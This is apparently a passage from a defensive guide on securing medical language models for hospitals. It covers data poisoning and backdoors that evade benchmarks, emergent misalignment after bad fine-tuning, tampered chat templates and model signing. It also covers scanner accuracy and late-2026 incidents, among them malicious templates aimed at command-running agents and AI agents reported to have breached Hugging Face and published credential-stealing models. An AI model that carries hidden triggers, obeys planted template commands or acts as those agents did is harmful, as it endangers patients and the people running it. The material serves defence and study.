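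The benchmarks miss the harm because their questions cover other topics. A model can answer thousands of exam questions correctly and still give terrible advice about one vaccine. A hospital could fix this part of the problem by testing the model on the task it will perform. Tests on the 200 notes exposed every poisoned model, and a hospital that ran a similar test would have noticed that GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination for 60% of patients.

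Such a test still needs a sensible baseline. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for all of the test patients and Llama-2 70B for only 8%, although nobody had poisoned it. A hospital that saw only the 8% figure might reasonably suspect an attack, or might decide that the model was just cautious. The right answer is clearer for drug interactions, and a pharmacist can supply it.

Backdoors are harder to detect, because the test notes may never contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models behaved normally on requests without the trigger, even when those requests contained something similar to it, and did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard language benchmarks. Goh and colleagues recommend newer benchmarks that make a model reason through a whole case, because they think corrupted logic is more likely to show up there. That seems plausible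 for misinformation like the kind Alber and colleagues studied, but these benchmarks would do little to detect a backdoor that isn't triggered during the test.

Models that nobody has attacked can also have faults that good benchmark scores don't reveal. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) examined medical models on 240 cases that senior clinicians wrote from scratch, so no model could have seen them in training. The cases included warning signs that a safe model should notice. A gap between exam scores and safe behaviour therefore doesn't prove poisoning, but a hospital has to check for it whatever the cause.

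### Signs that a poisoned model may show

Yang and colleagues looked for traces of poisoning in the model's weights. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B using LoRA, a common type of adapter that stores its changes in pairs of small matrices called A and B. They compared the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value in a set of weights, across adapters trained on data with 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned samples. The norm tended to be larger when more of the training data was poisoned, and the difference was clearer in the B matrices.

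Measuring adapter weights is an interesting lead, but hospitals can't yet use it as a test. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell whether one adapter's weights are unusually large without a clean model for comparison. The evidence covers only one base model and very high shares of poisoned data. A merged model, like the one in the discharge-summary case, has no separate adapter to measure.

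The team also tried shrinking the larger adapter weights to undo the damage. In the best case, the attack's success rate for unnecessary X-rays fell from 100% to 72%, which would still leave the model unusable. Rewording the input before it reached the model helped more with GPT-4o than with Llama-3.3, and most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers had trained the poisoned models to handle reworded input. GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate when asked to tell malicious answers from clean ones. Guessing would be right about half the time, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly all the malicious answers as clean.

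Fine-tuning on bad medical data may also cause detectable misbehaviour outside medicine. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic health questions with incorrect answers. The model then made malicious or illegal suggestions on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance had the same effect, and that model proposed robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more of this behaviour than obvious ones, and correct answers did not cause it.

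*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Of its 1,344 responses to prompts on other subjects, 26.8% were misaligned. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers have reproduced the effect in several model families, and with adapters of the smallest possible rank, which change very little of the model. Even a small adapter used by a hospital could therefore have this effect.

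These experiments used training sets full of deliberately wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues used natural text written by people, they saw broad misbehaviour only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. Honest mistakes in a hospital's notes are therefore less likely to cause broad misbehaviour, though a model can still learn the mistakes themselves. Bizarre answers to everyday questions would be a good reason to stop and examine the training data, but normal answers are only weak evidence that the data are sound, because a model with a backdoor can still answer everyday questions normally.

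Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output rather than its weights. Their method compares medical statements in the output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In their tests, it caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its precision was 81.3%, according to the review of clinical challenges, so nearly one alarm in five was false. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 85.7%. According to NYU Langone, the method works with any model, in near-real time, on consumer-grade hardware.

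A hospital should expect a higher proportion of false alarms than that, because precision falls when harmful statements are rarer than they were in the test. The check can also miss omissions, which matter in discharge summaries. If the model leaves out that a patient has stopped taking blood thinners, every remaining statement may still agree with the knowledge graph. A person or another program has to compare the summary with the patient's notes to catch the omission.

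### Estimates of how long poisoning would go unnoticed

Abtahi's figures for how quickly a hospital would detect an attack are estimates, not measurements. They come from a threat analysis that applies the results of 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 to eight hypothetical attacks on health systems. The analysis includes no new experiments. The table separates measured results from the analysis's estimates.

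| Figure in Abtahi's analysis | Kind of figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 100–500 poisoned samples can be enough, usually with success rates of 60% or more | Measured, but mostly not on medical systems | Laboratory studies of text, image and other models |
| A hospital would commonly take 6–12 months to detect the attack | Estimated | Expert judgement |
| Detection would take 3–5 years for a model that allocates organ transplants | Estimated, with low confidence | Extrapolation |
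| One poisoned vendor model could affect 50–200 institutions | Estimated | Research on persistent backdoors and comparison with the SolarWinds attack |

SolarWinds is a software company whose compromised updates reached thousands of organisations. The analysis lists the delay of 6 to 12 months among its empirical findings, but elsewhere it attributes all such time frames to expert judgement. Measuring the delay would require real attacks to study, and the analysis has none.

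The measured figures also need careful interpretation, because Abtahi's own summary of the evidence relies on standard language datasets for clinical documentation and largely on collections of everyday photographs for medical imaging. These studies support the general point that a small number of samples can create a backdoor, but they do not establish that 100 to 500 would be enough for any medical task. The experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest that some kinds of harm take many more.

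Still, a delay of months is believable. Abtahi argues that a poisoned model's errors could look like ordinary bias or the normal variation between doctors. Comparing records across patients and hospitals might reveal a pattern, but privacy rules can make that harder. Both arguments are reasonable, and a hospital can act on them even if it doubts the number.

### From the laboratory to the ward

None of these works describes a real case of a poisoned language model in a hospital. Abtahi states that the eight scenarios are not documented incidents, and Goh and colleagues, writing in October 2026, name no hospital case. Goh and colleagues write that the clinical stakes "are not theoretical", but their evidence for this is the simulation by Alber and colleagues.

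The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack would look like a model making ordinary errors, and a hospital might replace the model without learning why it failed. But the experiments leave out several obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers had full control of the training data, while an outsider would first have to get false text into a dataset and past any filters. Souly and colleagues note that earlier research found this feasible for text on the public web, but that it is less well studied for fine-tuning data. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

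The poison would then have to survive the rest of the chain, which in the discharge-summary case means two rounds of fine-tuning, a merge and a quantisation. None of these experiments followed a poisoned model through all of those steps. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their open models in 4-bit quantised form, and the models still learned the harmful behaviour, so low precision alone is not a safeguard.

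The harm from poisoning also depends on the model's task. Alber and colleagues tested models' medical knowledge, while a discharge summary mostly repeats facts from the patient's notes. False information about a drug probably does less damage when those notes give the correct dose. It would do more if the hospital later let the same model suggest treatments. Doctors also read and sign each summary, which should catch crude errors like an unexplained ibuprofen prescription. They are less likely to notice a missing line, or a wrong one with a convincing reason attached.

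An attacker may skip poisoning and use an easier method. Yang and colleagues got similar results without any training by changing the hidden instructions that accompany each request. This reduced GPT-4o's rate of vaccine recommendations from 88.1% to 6.5%. An open-weight model's chat template can carry such instructions, so an unexplained change to that small file deserves as much suspicion as a change to the weights.

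*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents or take actions on their own, instructions hidden in a web page or a clinical note are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. A model that only drafts summaries from a hospital's own notes is less exposed, but those notes may include letters and documents from outside.

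## Checking who published a model and whether it has changed

A hospital can detect a change to a chat template or any other file only if it has a reliable record of the original, which model signing provides. A signature protects files as they pass from one organisation to another, but it cannot reveal poisoned training data.

### How model signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open standard for checking who published a model and whether it has changed. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a single signature that covers a whole set of files, including weights, settings and tokenizer.

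*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature covering all of a model's files over a separate signature for each file. With separate signatures, a folder might combine the vendor's weights from March with its chat template from January. Both signatures would be valid, although the vendor never approved that combination.

In the discharge-summary case, the vendor and the hospital would use OMS at handover C as follows.

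1. The vendor's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. The software lists each file with its hash in a document called the manifest.
3. The vendor signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file beside the model's own files.
4. The hospital downloads everything. Its software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the identity the hospital expects.
5. The software hashes the files on the hospital's disk and compares each result with the manifest. The model passes only if all of them match.

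The signature is a separate file, so the method works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged. Signers can hash a very large file in portions to save time. They can also compute a single hash from the manifest to identify the whole model in a contract or test report.

The expected identity in step 4 is easy to overlook, but it matters because anyone can sign a model, and an impostor's signature will be valid for the impostor's own key. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for checking its Granite models, therefore has users specify the exact signing address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the IBM login service that authenticates it, so a signature from any other address would fail.

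### Whose key the hospital trusts

OMS allows several kinds of key, and each requires the hospital to trust something different.

The simplest way to sign a model is with a company key, which the vendor generates itself. Nobody else is involved, but the vendor has to protect the secret key for years, and CoSAI warns that a thief who obtains it can sign malicious models. The vendor can also put its public key in a certificate it signs itself, though Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* cautions that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

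With a certificate chain, a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named company. The authority may be a commercial one or part of the company's own IT department. The hospital stores the authority's root certificate and can then accept a new key from the vendor without another exchange. The hospital also depends on the authority to check identities properly, and the vendor must still protect a secret key.

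Sigstore, a public signing service, lets publishers sign models without keeping a secret key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process. An employee or an automated training system logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's own login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the signature to this identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so the hospital can still verify the model after the certificate has expired.

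The login account then becomes the target, because anyone who takes it over can sign models in the vendor's name and pass the hospital's check. The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly delete an entry, and the vendor can discover the misuse by checking it. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the documentation for the OMS software, advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A hospital could require this monitoring in its contract with the vendor.

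| Method | What the hospital needs beforehand | What it trusts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company key | The vendor's public key | The vendor's care of its secret key | A thief can sign until the hospital stops accepting the key |
| Certificate chain | The authority's root certificate and the vendor's exact name | The vendor's care of its key and the authority's identity checks | A careless authority could certify an impostor |
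| Sigstore | The vendor's signing identity and login provider | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and its log | Someone who takes over the account can sign |

For a hospital that buys from a handful of vendors, a company key exchanged when both sides sign the contract is probably good enough. Sigstore is more useful for public models, whose publishers have no direct contact with most of the people who download them. A vendor that doesn't want a public record of its releases can run a private Sigstore, which *model-signing 1.1.1* explains how to set up.

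### Checking the discharge-summary model

The hospital should get the vendor's signing identity or public key from the contract, not from the email that announces the download. It should then verify the signature before anyone opens a model file, since opening a pickle file can run code.

One check isn't enough, because files can also change on the hospital's own disks. CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before loading it into memory. The OpenSSF project page adds a check whenever someone uses the model as the input for another model. The hospital would therefore check the vendor's files again before training its adapter at step 4. Each check takes a couple of minutes.

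After a successful check, the hospital stores the signature file, which contains the manifest, in its model inventory. It also records the identity it checked against, the model's revision, the date, the version of the checking software and who ran the check. These records let the hospital repeat the check years later, even if the vendor has closed.

Suppose now that the check fails. The table shows what the hospital would find, with invented hashes cut to eight characters.

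| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the hospital's copy | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e09ab | 7c1e09ab | Yes |
| config.json | 51d3f820 | 51d3f820 | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | e90b44c7 | e90b44c7 | Yes |
| chat_template.jinja | 2fa6d13e | b8047c95 | No |
| README.md | 0d72ee61 | 0d72ee61 | Yes |

The whole model fails verification even though the weights are intact. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the software's error message now includes details of what caused the mismatch, so staff know where to start looking.

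A file may fail the check for a harmless reason. For example, a program may have converted the template's line endings from Unix to Windows style. IBM reminds users to make sure the weights have arrived, because git, which many hubs use to store files, can leave a small placeholder in place of a large file. The hospital should keep the failed copy, download a fresh one and call a known contact at the vendor. If the new copy fails on the same file, the problem is probably at the vendor or the hub.

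Staff under pressure may be tempted to clear the error by telling the software to skip the file. IBM's own instructions skip two items that git uses for its records, which is reasonable. Another option ignores files that are in the folder but not in the manifest, so someone could add a pickle file and the model would still pass. A hospital should write down which exceptions it allows, and these should never include a chat template or anything that can run.

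### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The agent system got in through a malicious dataset that the company's servers processed, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved, according to Fortune (2026).

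Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted apps, including the models that hospitals and vendors download. It made a stronger claim about its own published software packages, which it called "verified clean".

A fuller report followed in late July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the report found no unauthorised change to the company's code and no unauthorised package released through its software supply chain. Dubach stresses that the absence of a malicious release doesn't show that the intruder lacked the access to make one.

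There is no public sign that anyone downloaded an altered model because of this breach. But a hash on a model's web page is weak protection against such breaches, because an intruder with enough access to the hub could change both the weights and the hash.

The site's "verified" labels have the same weakness. Hugging Face puts them on changes that users have signed with a personal key, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that the site didn't publish the keys at the time, so the researchers had to rely on the labels to tell which signatures were valid. Without the keys, outsiders have to trust that the site is working properly, and after a break-in it may not be.

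A publisher's signature gives much better protection against a compromised hub, provided that the secret key or login account is independent of the hub. An intruder could delete the signature or swap the files, but could not produce a new signature under the publisher's identity. The protection is weaker when the hub signs on the publisher's behalf. In a design that Google tested with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, the hub vouches for the uploader's identity. An intruder who controlled that part of the hub might be able to obtain signatures in other people's names, though the public log would record them. For such hubs, CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model is too strong.

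NVIDIA's certificate raises a similar problem. The company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has users download it from the same online catalogue that supplies the models. A hospital that downloaded it again for every check would be trusting the catalogue for both the model and the certificate used to verify it. It is safer to download the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA by another route and keep it for later checks.

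For an unsigned model, a vendor's best evidence is its own earlier records. If the vendor saved the hashes of its base model in May 2026 and the same revision has the same hashes today, nobody changed those files in between. A vendor that first downloaded the model during the breach has no earlier hashes to compare, but could ask the developer or an earlier user for theirs.

Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let programs act for an account. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) points out that any member with write permission in an organisation on the hub can modify all of the organisation's models. One stolen token may therefore expose every model a vendor publishes there to tampering.

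### What a signature leaves uncovered

The original developer's signature doesn't cover the weights the vendor creates at step 3. CoSAI says that anyone who alters a model, by fine-tuning, quantisation or any other means, also becomes a producer and must sign the result.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes current methods for requiring a complete new measurement of the model even after a minor update. This could be a burden for a company that retrains very large models every day, but it takes only minutes of computing for an 8-billion-parameter model that changes a few times a year.

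A harder problem is that the new signatures don't refer to one another. If everyone in the discharge-summary case signs, the hospital has signatures from the developer, the vendor, its own staff and the contractor. Each signature shows who approved a set of files, but none shows that the vendor started from the developer's model or that the contractor quantised the weights the hospital sent.

Some signatures also leave out files that the hospital uses. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, warn that organisations routinely verify weights while leaving templates and settings weakly protected. An OMS signature over the complete folder covers these too. A hospital should therefore read the manifest once to check that it lists every file the hospital uses, instead of assuming that a signature covers them all.

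Even a complete signature doesn't guarantee how well a model works, as CoSAI acknowledges. A vendor can sign a claim about a test score along with the files, but the hospital knows only that the vendor made the claim.

### Why quantised copies are hard to verify

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how far people can verify the quantised models they use. They tested whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get a bit-for-bit identical file. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that had no weight file, and examined one file from each of the other 198.

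None of the 198 repositories had everything needed to pass: retrievable full-precision weights, any calibration data used in the conversion, and a record of the software version and the computing environment.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because GGUF has no standard field for the software version or environment, so no file could have passed on its built-in information alone. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards and found 19 that gave the release of llama.cpp, the program commonly used for the conversion, but none that gave the compiler, processor type or relevant build setting. The source files were much easier to find. They were available for 148 repositories, if a parent model's weights are counted as the source for a fine-tuned model. Only 111 repositories contained their own full-precision copy.

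The environment matters because processors can round differently. Some multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round after each step. In the common GGUF formats, the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a scale for the block, and searches for the scale that gives the least error. When two scales are almost equally good, the tiny difference in rounding can change which one the software picks, and therefore the stored numbers.

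Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer and a Linux machine. With default settings, the two machines produced different results in three of the four formats. When they turned off the combined operation, all four matched. Turning it off raised perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still did not turn it off by default.

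They then tried to recreate published files, but could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files in four Qwen repositories from the model cards alone. Two missing details explained most of the failures: the rounding setting and the precision of each part of the model. The publisher had kept some parts at higher precision than the standard recipe for that label. Using both details, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tested on an Intel-type processor, and five of the eight on an Arm processor. The one file that never matched came from an older software release, and they could not work out what environment had produced it.

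Calibration also made quantised files harder to reproduce. Many people who quantise models first run them on sample text to estimate which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same text and software release and got slightly different estimates, which changed 141 of the 335 arrays of weights in the finished file. An outsider trying to reproduce a file therefore needs the calibration file containing the original estimates, not just the sample text.

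### Why an approximate match is not enough

If untampered copies of a model can differ, a hospital might decide to accept one that nearly matches its own. Liu and Tsai also tested this approach, and their statistical checks caught most random tampering. But changes to just under 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among the legitimate differences between machines. A small, targeted change altered the model's answer to a question and passed every statistical check they tried.

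Checking a random sample of the file also works poorly. If someone has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and the hospital recreates *k* blocks chosen at random, its chance of finding an altered block is at most *km/N*. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 31 million blocks of 256 weights. If only one is altered, the hospital has a one in ten chance of finding it by checking a tenth of the file, or over 3 million blocks, and would have to check nearly all of the file to be nearly certain of finding it.

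An exact match is therefore the only safe standard, but it shows only that the quantised file was faithfully converted from the original. An attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until someone quantises it. Repeating the conversion would reproduce the harmful file exactly, and every signature would be valid. Hospitals have good reason, then, to run their clinical tests on the quantised file that the wards will use as well as on the larger original.

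### Proposals for linking each version to the last

Signing the whole repository at every handover is the easiest improvement, and existing software can do it. The other proposals try to link each version to the next.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a company signs its models. At the second, it also links each signature to those of the models it built on. At the third, it adds signed details of how it made the model, which software can check against the buyer's rules. The discharge-summary case needs the second level. As of September 2025, support for signed records of how a model was made was only planned for future releases of the OMS software, so a hospital that wants these records now may have to agree on its own format with the vendor.

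*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer the model gives. The record for quantisation contains the hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the conversion program, plus the size of the error in each layer. In the discharge-summary case, if the contractor quantised an old version by mistake, the hospital could detect this without repeating the conversion, because the recorded hash of the original weights would not match the hash of its merged weights.

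It would protect less against a dishonest contractor, who could write a false record. Liu and Tsai note that a small targeted change can stay within the permitted error. They also note that a hash of the conversion program identifies the program but doesn't show how to rebuild it on another machine. Sharif's signature covers only the original weights, so the template needs separate protection.

The proposal has no official standing. It is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and the March 31, 2026 version was due to expire on October 2. Its signature method is not resistant to quantum computers, a problem Sharif leaves to a later revision.

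Liu and Tsai want conversions that anyone can repeat. Whoever quantises a model would sign a list of everything used in the conversion: the source weights, the exact recipe, the calibration file, the template and other non-weight parts, and the software environment. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log. Debian, a free operating system, is a good precedent. When its testers rebuilt its packages for one common type of processor, over 96% came out identical.

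This would work well for popular public models. But the discharge-summary model is private, so volunteers cannot rebuild it, and the hospital would have to repeat the contractor's work itself. A hospital that can do that has little need for the contractor, and many hospitals could realistically quantise the model in-house because the llama.cpp conversion runs on an ordinary processor. If the hospital does keep the contractor, it should at least ask for the full list of inputs, so that a specialist could repeat the conversion after an incident.

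### Who signs models today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It began a month before OpenSSF launched version 1.0 of the signing software. Signed models have a badge, and users can verify the files themselves with free tools. NVIDIA signs models just before publication. However, CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between training and release.

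NVIDIA's illustration of the badge shows a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on such a copy confirms that NVIDIA published it. A vendor that wants to know whether the files match Meta's still has to compare them with Meta's release.

It is less clear whether Kaggle has integrated OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it among the hubs that have, but then describes an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, the hub signed each model automatically during upload. This would probably increase the number of signed models faster than asking every author to learn a new tool, but it would also increase dependence on the hub. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

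Hugging Face has long let users sign their changes to a repository. In 2023, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%), and only two verified organisations had such a repository. The count predates OMS and may be badly out of date. A publisher can also put an OMS signature in a Hugging Face repository, since it is an ordinary file, but anyone who downloads the model has to know to check it.

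*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) concludes that publishers have begun signing models in earnest, but companies that download and run them still enforce signature checks manually. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that could automate these checks for organisations that use Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The tool verifies a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, but only if staff have labelled that program for checking, so the model goes unchecked if they forget.

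A hospital has little influence over whether the developer of a base model signs it, but much more over its own vendor. It can refuse any model or later update from the vendor that lacks a signature covering the complete model folder.

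## Scanning model files before they enter the network

A signature shows who approved a model, but the publisher of a malicious model can sign it too. So a hospital or vendor also has to check downloaded files for harmful code, and scanners can do most of this automatically. In the discharge-summary case, the vendor would scan the base model at handover B. The hospital would scan what it receives from the vendor at handover C and from the contractor at handover E.

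### What hub scanners look for

Hugging Face, the largest model hub, scans a repository for malware every time it changes, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, which has extended it to cover threats specific to AI models. A separate scan lists the functions that each pickle file would import and highlights any that look suspicious.

Hugging Face also searches for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that publishers have uploaded by accident. It emails the owner if a leaked secret still works, according to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights*. This mainly protects publishers, but it also makes it harder for attackers to use stolen keys to tamper with their models.

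Three outside companies add their own results. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, covers exploits in pickle, Keras (a machine-learning library) and other formats. Hugging Face also says that JFrog's scanner analyses what the code inside a model file would do, to reduce false alarms, since such code is often harmless. In October, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced that its results would appear on the hub, with a link to the full report when it finds a file unsafe.

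Users see these results beside each file. A missing result can mean that the scan is waiting or running, or that it failed. If any file is unsafe, a warning appears for the whole repository. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found that a file's overall label is the most severe result from any scanner. They also saw the label "Safe" on a file in a format that none of the scanners supported, so the label can mean that no scanner could check the file. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user. The other four hubs that Digregorio and colleagues studied, including Kaggle, documented no scanning.

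All of these scanners look for harmful code, so they cannot detect harmful behaviour stored in the weights. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in a valid file, and a scanner has no pattern to match them against. The poisoned models that Yang and colleagues trained to recommend a dangerous drug combination would pass every scan if saved as safetensors, and only tests of their behaviour could expose them.

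### Malicious models found in late 2026

On November 26, 2026, a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious, all GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the five had 2,428 downloads.

Two of the model files contained a hidden Windows program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. Their chat templates made the model show users a command that would start the program. The other three had templates aimed at AI agents with permission to run commands. Downloads shouldn't be counted as victims, because loading the files did no harm by itself and some people may have downloaded a model more than once. A doctor who saw a command at the top of a discharge summary would probably report it, but a technician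 trying out the model might run it.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files of five malicious models on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Malspark's scan analysed 572,184 chat templates, which ordinary malware scanners don't check. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, on November 28.

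A month earlier, Pluto Security had found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, which posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. They had more than 32,000 downloads, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). One repository, which contained no model, accounted for 28,412 of these. The code installed cryptocurrency miners, and some versions gave the attacker remote access. It ran only if the user allowed remote code, meaning custom code from the repository.

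Neither Protect AI's scanner nor JFrog's raised an alert. Pluto's researchers found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account, and hospitals cannot rely on attackers making such mistakes. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, so some machines ran the code.

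On November 24, an AI agent published fake versions of the Llama and Mistral models that would steal passwords and keys from any server that ran their code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's investigation. The agent tested the first model on its own machine and so published its own keys. Hugging Face showed no warning for the second, which had no weights. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

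Attackers can fake popularity, so a buyer can't reliably avoid such models by choosing popular ones. The security company HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked a malicious repository posing as OpenAI's were probably automated. The repository's 244,000 downloads may also have been inflated, according to Claw Times.

The size of the weights is a better clue. A repository with almost no weights cannot contain an 8-billion-parameter model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model that should have had about 300 MB of weights. Its weights file was only about 10 kilobytes, which a size check would have caught, and it gave an attacker remote access to any computer that loaded it. The hub's scanners had not flagged it after three days, by which time it had been downloaded 108 times.

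### How accurate the scanners are

Ali and Case found that file with ModelShield, a scanner they built that loads each model in a controlled environment and records what it does to the computer. They ran it on 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious. They found none among 40,000 models from ModelScope and Kaggle. They then tested four existing scanners, which examine files without running them, on the 41 malicious models.

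*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models that use pickle. The table combines the results of the two studies. Its third column of figures comes from a separate test by Ali and Case on 252 harmless models from an older collection.

| Scanner | Harmless models flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Malicious models missed (Qin and colleagues) | Harmless models flagged (Ali and Case) | Share of the 41 malicious models caught (Ali and Case) |
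|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 56% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 29% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 36.1% | 93% |

The disagreement between the two studies about PickleScan matters most because Hugging Face uses it for its own pickle scan. PickleScan missed nothing in the first study and nearly half of the malicious models in the second. The second result is probably the better guide to what a hospital would find on the hub. Most of the malicious files in the first study came from a published collection of known attacks, while the 41 in the second were recent uploads, many of which used functions that were not on PickleScan's list of dangerous ones.

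The miss rates from Qin and colleagues also leave out files that a scanner couldn't process. All three scanners failed to process the same seven of the 92 malicious files. If a hospital's software accepts files that have no scan result, it would let those seven through, so staff should treat any file that can't be scanned as having failed the check.

Fickling's high catch rate is of little use because the tool flags nearly everything. Its results are also hard to reproduce. Ali and Case report that it caught only 2 of 84 malicious files in the older collection, but Qin and colleagues tested it on 83 of the same files and found that it caught almost all of them. The two teams probably ran the tool or interpreted its output differently. A hospital should therefore try a scanner on a few files it knows are harmless, and on a standard test file, before relying on published figures.

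Qin and colleagues also examined the labels that Hugging Face shows for pickle files in popular recent repositories. The labels were "safe" for 5,840 files, "caution" for 2,998 and "unsafe" for 21. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images, and used a flagged function for an ordinary purpose. The "caution" label covers about a third of the files, too many for a buyer to investigate individually.

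JFrog advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms from other scanners on the hub. Neither study tested this claim. Even if it is true, the scanner can still miss attacks, as it did with the fake Qwen2 models.

Newer tools raise fewer false alarms, though the results so far come from their own developers' tests. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, works out what a pickle file would do without running it, then asks a language model whether the behavior looks like normal loading. It flagged 0.7% of harmless files and missed no malicious ones. When the team replaced the language model with a smaller one from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker might also plant text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but the team acknowledges that more sophisticated ones could work.

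ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones in the older collection. Most of those 37 did nothing harmful when they ran (some only printed a message, for example), so missing them is understandable. But a scanner that watches behaviour can also miss code that waits for a particular date, input or type of computer. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

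### What an alarm means for staff

When Ali and Case ran the existing scanners on 10,000 models, the scanners together flagged 565, of which only 8 were malicious. They wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the harmless models, but that still meant about 70 false alarms for every malicious model they caught.

This happens because malicious models are rare. According to Faisal, Malspark's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, of which five were malicious. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, a lower rate than any in the table, would still raise about 2,263 false alarms.

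- Harmless repositories: 226,310 − 5 = 226,305
- False alarms: 1% of 226,305 ≈ 2,263
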